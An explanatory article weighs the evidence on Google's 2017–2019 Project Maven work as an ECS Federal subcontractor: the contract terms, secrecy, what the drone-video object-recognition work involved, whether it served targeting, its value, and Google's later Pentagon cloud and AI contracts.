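# Google's Project Maven contract: its terms, the subcontract through ECS Federal and the debate inside the company

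## How Google joined Project Maven through ECS Federal

Project Maven is a United States Department of Defense programme that applies machine learning to military intelligence. The Pentagon set it up in April 2017 as the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, and its first task was to analyse drone video. In September 2017 Google's cloud-computing division, Google Cloud, won a share of the work as a subcontractor of ECS Federal, a technology contractor in Virginia. The deal became public on 6 March 2018, when the technology site Gizmodo reported it. On 1 June, after staff protests, Google said it would let the contract lapse in March 2019. Neither Google nor the Pentagon has published the contract. Its terms are known from sources of varying reliability: leaked emails that journalists quoted in part, company statements, reporters' own descriptions and interviews given years later.

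Google called the work a pilot. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company was giving the Pentagon TensorFlow APIs to help military analysts detect objects in images, according to a statement reproduced in *Google eyes*, a post on the blog Geographical Imaginations. TensorFlow is Google's free, open-source library for building and training machine-learning models, and an API (application programming interface) is the set of commands one program uses to work with another. A spokesperson also told Bloomberg that the technology was "for non-offensive uses only".

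The Intercept (2018), the news site that obtained the internal emails, wrote that Google "had sought to conceal the contract through a third-party contractor". The Intercept (2019) also wrote that Google's executives saw Maven as an "on-ramp to other lucrative defense contracting opportunities".

These accounts are partly compatible, since a small pilot can also be a quiet way into a large market. They differ on intent, especially on why Google worked for the Pentagon through ECS Federal.

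### Why the Pentagon wanted software to watch drone video

The American military had 1,100 drones, according to The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018), and human analysts had to interpret their footage. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, founded Maven with a memo of 26 April 2017. He wanted the new team to "turn the enormous volume of data available to DoD into actionable intelligence". One of the memo's goals, according to eWeek's *Google Putting AI Technology to Work Evaluating Military Drone Images*, was to reduce the human labour of analysing video.

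Maven used object recognition software, which finds and labels things in an image. The project's first phase covered cars, buildings and people. The software was meant to pick out points of interest for an analyst to look at first. Gregory Allen, then an adjunct fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told The Intercept that the developers had met the analysts very early and learned which parts of the job they hated and wanted a machine to do.

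Maven's software did not work well at first. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a history of Maven in 2026, described an early trial in Somalia. The software examined video one still frame at a time, finding an object in one frame and missing it in the next, so the labels flickered on the screen. The analysts found this distracting and soon stopped using the software.

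Work signed the founding memo, but two officers ran the programme. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan was its director and public face. Under him, Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel and intelligence officer, was chief of the project and led it day to day. Manson, who spoke with Cukor every Friday for a year, credits him with much of the vision behind it and traces that vision to his frustrations in Iraq and Afghanistan. American forces there had sophisticated weapons but poor records, even of the roadside bombs that were killing their own people. Cukor once took a computer server into Kandahar by helicopter and found it useful mainly as a heater. According to The Wire China, Manson has also named China's growing military strength as one reason for Maven.

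### Cukor's search for a Google partner

Maven's leaders openly wanted Silicon Valley's help. At an intelligence conference in 2017, Shanahan joked that Google would not tell the Pentagon what it had, "unless anyone from Google wants to whisper in my ear later". Google and the Pentagon already had a senior link in Eric Schmidt, former executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet. He chaired the Defense Innovation Board, which was urging the Pentagon to adopt machine learning and exchange experts with industry.

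According to Manson, Cukor regarded Google as the "global A team". He first wanted DeepMind, Google's London research laboratory, but could not get a reply. He then tried Google Brain, the company's in-house deep-learning group, and made no progress there either. Finally he approached Google Cloud, which did respond. It sold computing services to other organisations, was at an early stage and was looking for customers. This is Cukor's recollection, passed on by a reporter more than eight years later, so it is less reliable on details than a document from 2017 would be. If it is right, the Pentagon initiated the contact with Google.

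In a September 2017 email quoted in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), Aileen Black, who led Google's sales to the US government, described the deal to colleagues as a "5-month long race among AI heavyweights". Another Google executive on the thread named Amazon as a rival. Work's memo was written in April, five months earlier, so the race must have started almost as soon as Maven existed.

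Cukor may have courted Google, and Google may still have had to compete, as Black said. Manson gives a similar account of how Google was replaced. After Google left, Cukor flew to the data-analysis company Palantir to make his pitch, and several firms then competed to build a pilot. She thinks he always expected Palantir to win. There is no public record of who bid in 2017 or how the Pentagon chose. Even the month of the award comes from the emails, in which Google's staff discussed a deal they had just signed.

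### The contract chain

For Google's work on Maven, the Pentagon contracted with ECS Federal, which paid Google as a subcontractor. A prime contractor like ECS is responsible to the government for the whole job but can hire other companies for parts of it. By Black's figures, Google's share came to at least half of the total. The best evidence for this structure is her email, which says, "The contract is not direct with Google but through a partner (ECS)". *Easy as PAI (Publicly Available Information)* (Poulson, 2021) reports that the Pentagon later confirmed that Google had worked under ECS.

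Google's customer was formally ECS, but Google staff also met directly with the military. According to an internal Google timeline of the work, which The Intercept also obtained, Shanahan visited the Google team in October 2017, and Google staff travelled to an Air Force base a week later to meet the analysts who would use the software.

Google's subcontract would not have appeared in the main federal database of contracts, the Federal Procurement Data System, which lists awards to prime contractors. The government publishes data on subcontracts separately, on USASpending.gov. A journalist who searched the main database for Google in late 2017 would have had no reason to open an entry for ECS Federal, and might not have found one anyway, because the Pentagon's entries appear after a 90-day delay.

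Black's email is the only source for two further arrangements that kept the deal quiet. She wrote that "we have terms that prevent press releases from happening without our mutual consent" and that the Defense Department "will not say anything about Google without our approval".

The first sounds like an ordinary contract clause, since companies often agree that neither will announce a deal without the other. Black did not say whose consent was "mutual", but the word most naturally refers to Google and ECS. The second is more unusual because it gave a supplier a veto over what a government department would tell the public about that supplier. The Pentagon would not ordinarily be a party to a contract between ECS and Google, so the promise may have been a term in some other document or only an understanding, and the quoted lines don't show which.

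### Did Google use ECS to hide?

The Intercept wrote that Google's government sales team "noted that Project Maven had been concealed" through the ECS contract, but the word "concealed" is The Intercept's own and doesn't appear in the sentence it quoted from Black as support. In March 2018, the site had described the ECS route as "obscuring the relationship from the public". On 1 June, the day after it published the emails, it wrote that Google had "sought to conceal" the deal, which is a stronger claim because it concerns Google's purpose and not only the effect of the arrangement.

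Both the publicity terms and Black's September emails point to a wish for secrecy. The Intercept (2019) quoted a further line from the emails: "We will call tomorrow to reinforce the need to keep Google under the radar." It reported that she worried details would come out through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. She expected the news to get out eventually. For about six months afterward, Maven's leaders kept talking publicly about working with Silicon Valley, and it seems unlikely that they left out Google, the most famous company they had signed, by chance.

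None of this shows that anyone picked ECS to hide Google. ECS may have been involved simply because its job was to bring outside companies into the programme. It describes itself as "a lead Maven prime contractor since 2017" with that responsibility, and a company sheet on a federal purchasing site calls it Maven's prime integrator "since inception". These are marketing claims, but the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) broadly supports them. It lists four Maven contracts between September 2018 and February 2020, three of which ECS had won.

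Google's rivals Microsoft and Amazon later joined Project Maven through ECS too. Microsoft received about $30 million and Amazon about $20 million in subcontracts under three ECS deals, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft, Amazon Win Project Maven Contracts*. Microsoft's work began in 2019 and Amazon's in 2020, Data Center Dynamics reported. The Pentagon kept using ECS for these two companies after Google left, which would be strange if ECS had been there to hide Google's involvement.

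Large technology firms also routinely sell to the government through middlemen. Jack Poulson, a former Google employee who investigates military contracting for the nonprofit Tech Inquiry, went through the federal data by hand. In *Reports of a Silicon Valley/Military Divide Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, Poulson (2020) counted 384 awards to other companies that referred to Google, 477 for Amazon and 6,860 for Microsoft. A small share of these only mention the company in passing, and many must be for ordinary office software rather than work like analysing drone video. But he found that Amazon's cloud contracts with the defence, justice and homeland security departments ran almost entirely through intermediaries, and ECS was one of the main ones. Poulson criticises these arrangements because they make the contracts hard to trace, whether or not anyone intends it.

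The charge that Google used ECS as a cover is partly right. Google's sales staff wanted to keep the company's name out of sight, and the publicity terms helped them do that. The ECS subcontract helped too, but it looks like the way Maven normally bought things, and the published emails don't show that Google used it as a cover. The order of events could change this judgement. Google can hardly have chosen ECS as a disguise if ECS was already Maven's prime contractor when Google began competing for the work, but the suspicion would be much stronger if ECS came in only after Google had won. ECS dates its role to 2017 and gives no month.

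### The missing records

The Intercept tried to obtain the contract in March 2018, when it asked the Pentagon for documents on Maven's use of Google technology. The Pentagon found 5,000 pages and withheld all of them. The Intercept reported the refusal in March 2019. Officials said that some pages held trade secrets, internal deliberations or personal information, which the Freedom of Information Act protects. They withheld the full set under a separate law covering "critical infrastructure security information".

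Lisa Hershman, the department's acting chief management officer, defended the blanket exemption in a December 2018 memo. She argued that even small pieces of information about Maven would reveal the weaknesses of the Pentagon's approach to AI and help an adversary attack its systems and endanger lives. The argument has some force for test results or lists of what the software could not detect, but very little for the date of a subcontract or the wording of a press clause. The law gives explosives, hazardous chemicals and pipelines as examples. Steven Aftergood, who directed the Federation of American Scientists' project on government secrecy, doubted that 5,000 pages could contain nothing fit for release. He called the exemption "the path of least resistance" for an agency that would rather not review them.

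Poulson later found that the government had deleted public records of two ECS contracts, one codenamed Pavement, for 142 million dollars under Maven, and a related one for about 52 million dollars. Poulson reports in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* that a defence official took ten days to answer his questions and then cited two provisions of the federal purchasing rules. One lets agencies withhold contract data for reasons that include national security, and the other exempts agencies that the rules do not bind. The official would not tell him which agency was involved or whether national security was the reason.

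The federal contract numbers rule out Pavement as a case of the Pentagon erasing Google's contract. Each number includes the fiscal year of the award, and the Pentagon's fiscal year begins in October. Poulson (2022), in *Data Fusion, “Publicly Available Information”, and Project Maven*, lists the numbers of ECS's Maven contracts alongside the inspector general's findings. Together, the two sources date the contracts closely enough to compare them with Google's time on the project.

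| ECS contract | Number | Date of award | Google's position at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Maven work, with Google as subcontractor | Not public | By September 2017, from Google's emails | Joining |
| Kubera | W911QX18C0037 | September 2018 | Had announced its exit; contract still running |
| Pavement (record deleted) | W911QX20C0019 | October 2019 to February 2020 | Gone since March 2019 |
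| Avalanche | W911QX20C0023 | After February 2020 | Gone |

The contract that brought Google into Project Maven is the only one without a number. The inspector general reported that Army Contracting Command's office at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland signed the later awards and that the Army Research Laboratory helped oversee them. The same offices may well have handled the 2017 deal, but the inspector general's review starts a year too late to confirm it.

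Google is also not among the subcontractors listed under the three ECS awards that Poulson examined. He did find Carahsoft, a reseller whose many suppliers include Google, credited with an algorithm for detecting objects. Carahsoft could have been another intermediary between Google and the Pentagon, or the algorithm could have come from a different supplier. Google's absence from the lists proves little, because all three awards came after the deal Google signed.

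An earlier, classified inspector general's evaluation of Maven, from November 2019, may cover the first contract. Tech Inquiry requested a copy in January 2022, and that March the agencies involved were still deciding whether to declassify it.

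## What Google supplied and whether it was for targeting

Google's public account of its Maven work rests on a statement that a spokesperson gave Gizmodo in March 2018. *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, by Conger and Cameron, reports that the spokesperson called the TensorFlow APIs "open source" and the data unclassified. The spokesperson also said that people would review the images the software flagged and that the technology was for "non-offensive uses only". A Pentagon spokesperson told Gizmodo that Maven does not discuss contract details or name its contractors and subcontractors.

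### The case for a modest pilot

The most important phrase in Google's statement is "open source". Google publishes TensorFlow's code, and anyone may download, change and use it for free. The Washington Times (2018) pointed out that people throughout the industry had been using it for years. The Pentagon or any other military could have used it without asking Google. On this account, Google gave the military only what was already available to everyone.

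Free tools could already do a fair amount. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Bateman and Manson (2026) discussed a presentation in which the Maven team demonstrated a well-known open-source program on a scene from a James Bond film. The program displayed labels such as "motorbike" and "basket" as Bond rode through a market.

The claim about unclassified data is believable too. Amazon and Microsoft sold cloud services built to hold secret information, but Conger and Cameron noted that Google did not.

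Calling the software "open source" does not fully explain the contract, since a free download needs no such agreement and ECS was paying Google millions of dollars of Pentagon money. TensorFlow's licence also lets people use it for any purpose, including weapons, so Google could not have restricted TensorFlow itself to non-offensive uses. Either the restriction applied to something else Google was supplying, or it was only Google's description of what the Pentagon meant to do.

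### From labelled images to boxes on a screen

To recognise a truck with TensorFlow, someone has to build a model and train it on examples. People first go through thousands of images, drawing a box around each object and labelling it, for example as "truck" or "person". During training, the software compares the model's predicted labels with the human ones and adjusts the model to reduce the error. The trained model then processes new video one frame at a time, drawing boxes, each with a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Boxes that score below a chosen threshold don't appear on the screen, and an analyst checks the rest.

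In a 2017 press release quoted by 9to5Google, the Pentagon said that Maven would begin with "38 classes of objects", but it did not publish the list. Two years later, The Intercept reported that the public still did not know what the 38 classes were or how often the software raised false alarms.

Suppose a video frame shows three trucks and a market stall with a canvas roof. The model correctly labels the two trucks in the open, with scores of 0.92 and 0.78. It also labels the stall as a truck, with a score of 0.63, and gives the third truck, which is half hidden under a tree, only 0.41. If the threshold is 0.5, the analyst sees boxes around the two open trucks and the stall, but not the hidden truck. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would remove the box around the stall but still miss the hidden truck. Lowering it to 0.4 would catch the hidden truck, but it would keep the stall and add many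 other false alarms over hours of video.

Human reviewers are much better at catching false detections than missed objects. An analyst can dismiss a wrongly flagged stall in a second or two, but nothing on the screen prompts anyone to look for an object the software missed under a tree.

Maven's early software made plenty of both kinds of error. In a Middle East trial on video from a small ScanEagle drone, described in UAS Vision, the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time after a few days, and around 80% just over a week in, after a handful of updates. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, reports a worse result for Maven's early period, when more than half of the detections were wrong. The two accounts may well measure different things in different places.

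A model also depends heavily on the images it was trained on. Manson explained in The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026) that after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Maven's algorithms could not recognise tanks in snow because they had been trained on images of deserts. The Americans had to collect new satellite images and retrain the algorithms. Much of the value of such a system therefore lies in the labelled images and the training, which TensorFlow does not include.

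Google also took on this work. The Intercept (2019) reported from leaked emails that in October 2017 Google sent raw images to CrowdFlower, a company that splits large jobs into small tasks for online workers. The images were wide-area motion imagery, which covers a whole town or a large part of a city at once. The Intercept called them satellite images, though this kind of footage usually comes from aircraft. Over the next month, engineers improved the instructions and the labelling began to show results. An account executive at CrowdFlower, by then renamed Figure Eight, confirmed that the workers had not known they were working for Google or for the military.

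The CrowdFlower job supports Google's statement that the images were unclassified. These images, at least, must have been, since Google could hardly have sent classified pictures to anonymous workers around the world. But the job undermines the claim that Google was only supplying a free library, because it shows Google commissioning training data for its customer.

### What Google's engineers were building

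The internal Google work timeline, which The Intercept quoted in part, describes a team making a product for particular users. Shanahan met 50 members of the team when he visited Google's Advanced Solutions Lab in October 2017. A week later, at Beale Air Force Base, Google staff met the analysts who were to be the "end users of our technology" and its main testers from June 2018. Google's engineers worked continually with the military to improve the product, including its user interface.

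The timeline describes the core of the work as "detection, classification, and (limited) tracking of certain classes of objects". Detection means noticing that an object is there, classification means naming it, and tracking means following it from frame to frame. Tracking goes further than flagging an image for review because it can show where a car came from and where it stopped. The engineers were also considering "more challenging use-cases" that would solve their users' real problems.

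Gizmodo's report of 1 June 2018, which broke the news of Google's exit, drew on internal emails. Google had put at least 10 employees on the project, according to Engadget's summary of the report, *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018). This is consistent with the figure of 50, which could count everybody who came to meet a visiting general, while the 10 could be the people assigned to Maven full time. Even 10 is a lot of people if Google was only supplying a library that anyone can download.

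The same Gizmodo report said Google had pitched a much more ambitious product, which Quartz summarized as a "Google-earth-like" surveillance tool covering an entire city. The emails did not name the city. Users could click on a building to "see everything associated with it" and monitor vehicles, people and large crowds in near-real time. Such a tool would need wide-area imagery of the kind Google sent to CrowdFlower, which suggests the plan was more than a sales pitch.

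Manson traces the idea to Cukor. She told Hendrix that Cukor hoped Google would provide "a kind of Google Earth for war" as well as the algorithms for drone video. He imagined a map covered in white dots, each marking something the software had found. An operator could click on a dot to get its coordinates and whatever else the military knew about it. Google left before building the tool. Manson's account comes from interviews years later and Gizmodo's from emails written at the time, so Cukor may have asked for the tool before Google pitched it.

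Google's statement was accurate about the library, then, but it left out most of what the engineers were doing with it.

### What became of the algorithms

The Pentagon kept using Google's work after Google decided to leave. Kraus writes that Google's algorithms supported Maven in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. If user testing began in June 2018 as planned, most of this use came after Google announced its exit. The Maven team then kept the algorithms running, with another company maintaining them, until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and stopped its Maven work.

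In a March 2019 email obtained by The Intercept, Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, wrote that an unnamed technology company would take over the work and use "off-the-shelf Google Cloud Platform" for some of it. He said this meant basic computing, not Google's AI services, and that Google's internal ethics review had approved the new company. He did not say which tasks would run on Google's servers or what Google would earn from them. The unnamed company may be the one that Apple bought, since the dates fit, but no published account identifies the two as the same.

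Walker's wording is also some of the best evidence of what Google supplied. He called the deal "our image-recognition contract" and wrote that Google had worked closely with the Pentagon on the transition. If Google had provided only TensorFlow, it would have had little to hand over, and another company would have had no reason to maintain "Google's algorithms" afterwards.

Manson told The Verge that Microsoft and Amazon took on a much bigger role in producing algorithms and supplying computing power after Google left. Palantir built the map, though it was reluctant at first because its people doubted that AI would take off and did not want to make a fancy display for other companies' results. The product became the Maven Smart System, which Manson told Bateman now draws on something like 179 data feeds. According to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026), the Pentagon's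 AI chief credits the system with replacing "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems.

### Two meanings of "non-offensive"

Google's description, "non-offensive", is accurate if it means that the software does not attack anything. The models Google worked on drew boxes on video for a person to check, and no published evidence suggests that they could aim or fire a weapon.

The phrase can also mean that nobody uses the results to decide what to attack, and on that reading the evidence is against Google. Some of it was public before Google signed. According to Conger and Cameron, Cukor told a technology conference in the summer of 2017 that people and computers would have to work closely together to help weapon systems detect objects. Manson told The Verge that she later asked one of her sources whether targeting strikes was meant to be part of Maven. "Yeah, of course, it's not like we're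 doing it for kicks," he replied, adding that the goal of the intelligence was "to take out high-value targets". She also told Hendrix that the project was trying from the beginning to put AI on drones themselves, and maybe on missiles.

Most of this is testimony given years later, and it concerns what the Pentagon wanted from Maven as a whole. Google may have agreed to a narrower job, with a promise that its models would stay out of targeting. No such promise is public, and Google would have struggled to enforce one. Manson told Hendrix that AI companies in general cannot see everything the military does with their tools on a classified network. The models also went to Afghanistan, where the United States was at war. An analyst there who found a truck with their help could pass its location to the people planning strikes.

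Manson gives Google's side some support. She says many of the military operators she interviewed wanted to save American lives and reduce harm to civilians, and that analysing intelligence is "not offensive" in that limited sense. Google could also point to the person reviewing each result, but that safeguard depends on how carefully the person looks. Kraus cites an officer who described agreeing with Maven's algorithms in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." He was not describing the early software that Google worked on, but his account shows how cursory human review can become.

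The term "non-offensive" fairly described what the software did but was misleading about what the Pentagon wanted it for. Employees and members of the public who read it in March 2018 would mainly have wanted to know whether Google was helping to choose targets, and they could easily have concluded that it was not.

### Would better recognition have saved civilians?

Some of Maven's defenders agree that the software was for targeting and argue that this is a reason to support it. In August 2021, during the withdrawal from Afghanistan, an American drone strike carried out without Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul. Kraus reports that a member of the Maven team blamed Google's resistance, writing on LinkedIn that the ten "would have been alive" if nobody had delayed the effort to put AI on drone video.

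A Google engineer who had opposed the company's work on Maven was unimpressed by such claims. "People always say it will save lives. And they don't really specify how," she said. Kraus thinks the engineer's complaint, taken literally, is easy to answer, because software can quickly spot civilians and warning signs that people miss. In at least one case, during a live raid, a Maven algorithm spotted someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

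The Kabul claim is harder to defend. The Americans had followed the car for hours and mistaken an aid worker for a bomber, and software that labelled the car on screen would not have corrected that mistake. It might have drawn their attention to the children nearby if it had detected them with enough confidence to mark them, so the claim isn't absurd. But Google had left the project more than two years earlier, and Microsoft and Amazon had taken over much of its work. To blame Google, one would need to know how much better Maven would have been in 2021 if Google had stayed, and nobody has shown that.

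Software that detects what people miss can also lead to civilian deaths. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars that draws on Manson's book, reports that Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. He said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim.

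If Barakat was telling the truth, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but the soldiers misidentified who was in it. The Maven team was still using Google's former algorithms somewhere at the time, but it is not public whose algorithm detected the vehicle.

Shabibi also looked at Somalia, where Maven's software arrived in December 2017. He found that harm to civilians rose afterwards, and he found no evidence that the software had reduced it. This is a good reason to doubt that Maven saved lives there, but it does not show that Maven caused deaths. The analysts in Somalia stopped using the first version almost at once, so it cannot have had much effect in the early months.

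Software that makes each strike more accurate could still lead to more civilian deaths overall because, as Kraus points out, faster targeting may tempt commanders to strike more often. An official told Manson that Maven's technology had taken the United States from under a hundred targets a day to a thousand, and that large language models had since made five thousand possible.

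## What the contract was worth and what business Google expected to follow

All the public figures for Google's Maven contract come from two Google executives. Diane Greene, Google Cloud's chief executive, told staff in 2018, after the deal became public, that it was worth $9 million. In September 2017, the other executive, Aileen Black, had given colleagues higher figures in the same email that described the ECS arrangement.

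| Figure | Who gave it, and when | What it covered | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9 million | Greene, to staff, 2018 | Google's contract | Press accounts of a staff meeting |
| $15 million over 18 months | Black, September 2017 | Google's share | Leaked email quoted by The Intercept |
| $25–30 million | Black, September 2017 | The whole deal, including ECS's part | Same email |
| $250 million a year | Black, September 2017 | Unclear: Maven's whole budget or Google's revenue | Same email |

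Some news stories credited Black's figures to Fei-Fei Li, Google Cloud's chief AI scientist, who was on the same email thread. Engadget made this mistake in *Google's military AI drone program may be more lucrative than it said* (2018) and later corrected it.

Black's $15 million is $10 million a year, and it was 50 to 60 per cent of the whole deal. Alphabet's revenue in 2017 was about $110.9 billion, so a year of Maven was worth roughly 47 minutes of the company's revenue. Google Cloud is a fairer comparison, since that division wanted the deal. Alphabet later put the division's 2017 revenue at about $4.1 billion, and $10 million is about a quarter of one per cent of that.

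The contract's dates give Black's figure some support. The contract was due to expire in March 2019, eighteen months after September 2017, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). She seems to have been describing the agreement Google had just signed, not a sales forecast.

Greene's $9 million is close to one year's share of Black's $15 million, so someone may have given her an annual figure, or the amount the Pentagon had committed up to then. No source says so. Greene withdrew the figure on 8 June 2018, when she wrote to staff that the contract "actually was a different number", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018), whose reporters saw the email. She said she had delayed the correction because it would have leaked, but she did not give the right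 number. The $15 million is therefore the better figure, though it rests on a single email.

### What did $250 million a year refer to?

The Intercept reported that Google expected its own revenue from military drone AI to rise from $15 million to $250 million a year. But Black's sentence is garbled: "As the program grows expect spend is budgeted at 250 M per year." She could have meant the Pentagon's spending with Google or the budget for all of Maven, which Google would share with ECS and every other supplier.

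The second reading fits her words better. "The program" is a natural name for Maven as a whole, and "budgeted" suggests a government plan. She also separated Google's share from the total earlier in the email, but mentions no share here.

Maven's later budgets also suggest that the $250 million in the email referred to the whole programme. Maven had $221 million in fiscal 2020, so Google could not have earned $250 million from it that year. The Pentagon requested $250 million for fiscal 2021. The exact match may be a coincidence, since the request came more than two years after the email, but it shows that $250 million was a realistic size for Maven as a whole. The Intercept supported its own reading by pointing out that, a month after the news broke, the Pentagon had given Maven another $100 million. That money also went to the programme, so it is evidence that Maven was growing but little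 evidence about Google's part of it.

Other outlets left out "per year". SiliconANGLE (2018) and Quartz both described a $15 million contract that could grow to $250 million, presenting an annual sum as the contract's total value.

The two readings suggest different motives for Google. If The Intercept is right, Google expected its Maven revenue to grow 25-fold, to the equivalent of 6 per cent of Google Cloud's 2017 revenue. That would have been reason enough to take the contract. If Black meant the programme's budget, Google's income depended on how much of the work it could keep. Half to 60 per cent of $250 million is $125–150 million a year, but nobody had promised Google that share, and a growing programme usually takes on more suppliers. Microsoft and Amazon later received only about $50 million between them. On this reading, Google's revenue from Maven was uncertain, and its stronger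 commercial reason for wanting the contract was the other business it might bring.

### The "priceless" security approval

A company needs the government's approval before its cloud can hold official data. The main scheme is FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, which sets stricter requirements when a breach would do more harm. BNN Bloomberg reported that approval at the "Moderate" level opened up almost 80 per cent of government cloud contracts. Amazon and Microsoft also had "High" approval, for more sensitive data, but Google did not. A company can show an approval to every later government customer, so it is useful far beyond the contract that prompted it.

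Black told her colleagues that the Pentagon was "really fast tracking" Google's certification, and called this "priceless". The dates only weakly support her claim of fast-tracking. Coalfire (2017), which audited Google for FedRAMP, told Google's customers in a letter that it had assessed the company's services at the Moderate level between 19 June and 15 October 2017. Google had therefore begun the process about three months before it won Maven. Coalfire expected the government's provisional approval on 7 February 2018, and Google announced it on 23 March, in a post by Krishnan (2018), *Extending GCP security to U.S. government customers through FedRAMP authorization*.

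Black may have been thinking of the next level, FedRAMP High. BNN Bloomberg, citing Gizmodo, reported that Google Cloud staff had said internally that Maven was fast-tracking a higher authorization. But Inside Defense's *Google gains 'FedRAMP High' cloud-services security authorization* reports that Google received High approval only after the Pentagon had chosen Microsoft for JEDI in October 2019. By then Google had been out of Maven for more than six months.

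Some of the delay may have come from inside the company. Early in 2018, a group of influential engineers refused to build an "air gap", which physically separates one customer's computers from everyone else's. Amazon and Microsoft already offered this to government agencies. One of BNN Bloomberg's sources said that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, told the engineers the feature would be postponed. Another said the engineers had only managed to reduce its scope. The air gap was not very difficult to build, and Google could have found other people to do it.

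### A small contract on the way to a large one

Black also wrote that Maven was "directly related" to a 13 September memo about moving the Pentagon "aggressively to the cloud". The memo was not among the leaked emails. The Intercept inferred that it was about the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, or JEDI, a plan for a Pentagon-wide cloud that officials had announced the day before.

The subject and the date make this a good inference, but JEDI had not yet become a $10 billion contract. Defense One's *Google is Pursuing the Pentagon’s Giant Cloud Contract Quietly* (2018) describes a general announcement in September 2017 that only later turned into a single ten-year contract. Black was probably linking Maven to a policy change that she expected to produce a lot of work, rather than to one contract of that size.

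Google's leaders already knew that the Defense Department would be moving to the cloud. In August 2017 the defence secretary, James Mattis, spent half a day with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its co-founder Sergey Brin, who was eager to show him what Google was learning about AI and the cloud. Mattis also met with Amazon on the trip. Officials told Defense One that he had deep reservations about the move before the trip and came back convinced that it was necessary.

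Google was behind in this market. Amazon had the largest cloud business, and Microsoft had closer links with the Pentagon. A senior defence official told Defense One that Google's "key differentiator" was its AI research. Maven gave Google a chance to demonstrate that research to the Pentagon, and the same official called the project a "pathfinder" for future work between the two.

If Maven had raised Google's chance of winning JEDI by one percentage point, the expected gain would have been up to $100 million in revenue over ten years, more than six times the $15 million in Black's email. Google could also have benefited without winning JEDI, because the official expected the runners-up to be well placed for other contracts. The Pentagon had spent $1.8 billion on cloud services in fiscal 2016. Data Center Knowledge's *Google Staff AI Revolt Jeopardizes Pentagon Cloud Deals* reported that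 DEOS, a separate deal for email and office software, was worth $8 billion over ten years. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, in a story carried by the NZ Herald, that Google's cloud executives saw Maven as leverage for winning more lucrative defence contracts.

The contract's price was tiny for Google, which supports the company's claim that Maven was minor. Greene called the project a "proof of concept" at a staff meeting in April 2018, though she did not explain what it was meant to prove. Google was also seeking FedRAMP approval before it had the contract, so it would have pursued government customers anyway. Maven may also have done little for Google's chances at JEDI. An analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence doubted that a department with so much sensitive data would move to Google, which had less experience than its rivals with the older systems that large agencies use. Black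 was a saleswoman reporting a deal she had just helped to close, so she had good reason to talk it up.

These are fair points about how much Maven could achieve, but they don't change what the people selling it hoped for. The leaked email and Bloomberg's sources give the same account of those hopes, and the contract's price was a poor indication of why Google wanted the work.

### From the JEDI withdrawal to Gemini on classified networks

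On 8 October 2018, four days before bids were due, Google said it would not compete for JEDI. Its statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*, gave two reasons: Google could not be sure the work would fit the AI principles it had published that June, and parts of the contract went beyond its government certifications. The second reason fits poorly with Black's forecast, because she had expected Maven to speed up certification.

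Google also had a commercial reason to leave the JEDI competition. Fortune (2018) reported that Google and other bidders had wanted the Pentagon to divide the contract among several companies, but the Pentagon insisted on one winner. Google was unlikely to win, so it gave up little by leaving. Black said that Google was "heavily pursuing" contracts open to more than one cloud provider, according to Edwards (2018).

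Google later got such a contract. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in 2021, after a legal challenge by Amazon, and replaced it with the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability. In December 2022 it divided the new contract among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. TechRadar's *Google's military cloud deal is still ruffling feathers internally* reports that Thomas Kurian, Greene's successor, told employees before the award that Google would be "proud" to work with the department. A place on the contract only entitles a company to compete for individual orders, and Washington Technology's *Google is ‘all in’ on government business* (2025) notes that these are rarely made public. It also reports that Google had added every branch of the military as a customer since 2022.

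In July 2025 Google announced a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million (Kelly, 2025, *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract to accelerate AI*). The Pentagon committed only $1,999,998 at the start, according to its notice, which is reproduced in EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025). That is a fifth of what Black's figures imply for one year of Maven.

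This time Google's public-sector subsidiary contracted directly with the Pentagon. The Intercept sued for records and obtained more than 400 pages on the matching contracts of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) found that the companies had agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage", for uses that included "warfighting". Google had avoided such language about Maven.

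Google's Gemini then became the first AI model on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform that grew from 80,000 users at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million daily users by June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). Google lost its head start in August 2026, when the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

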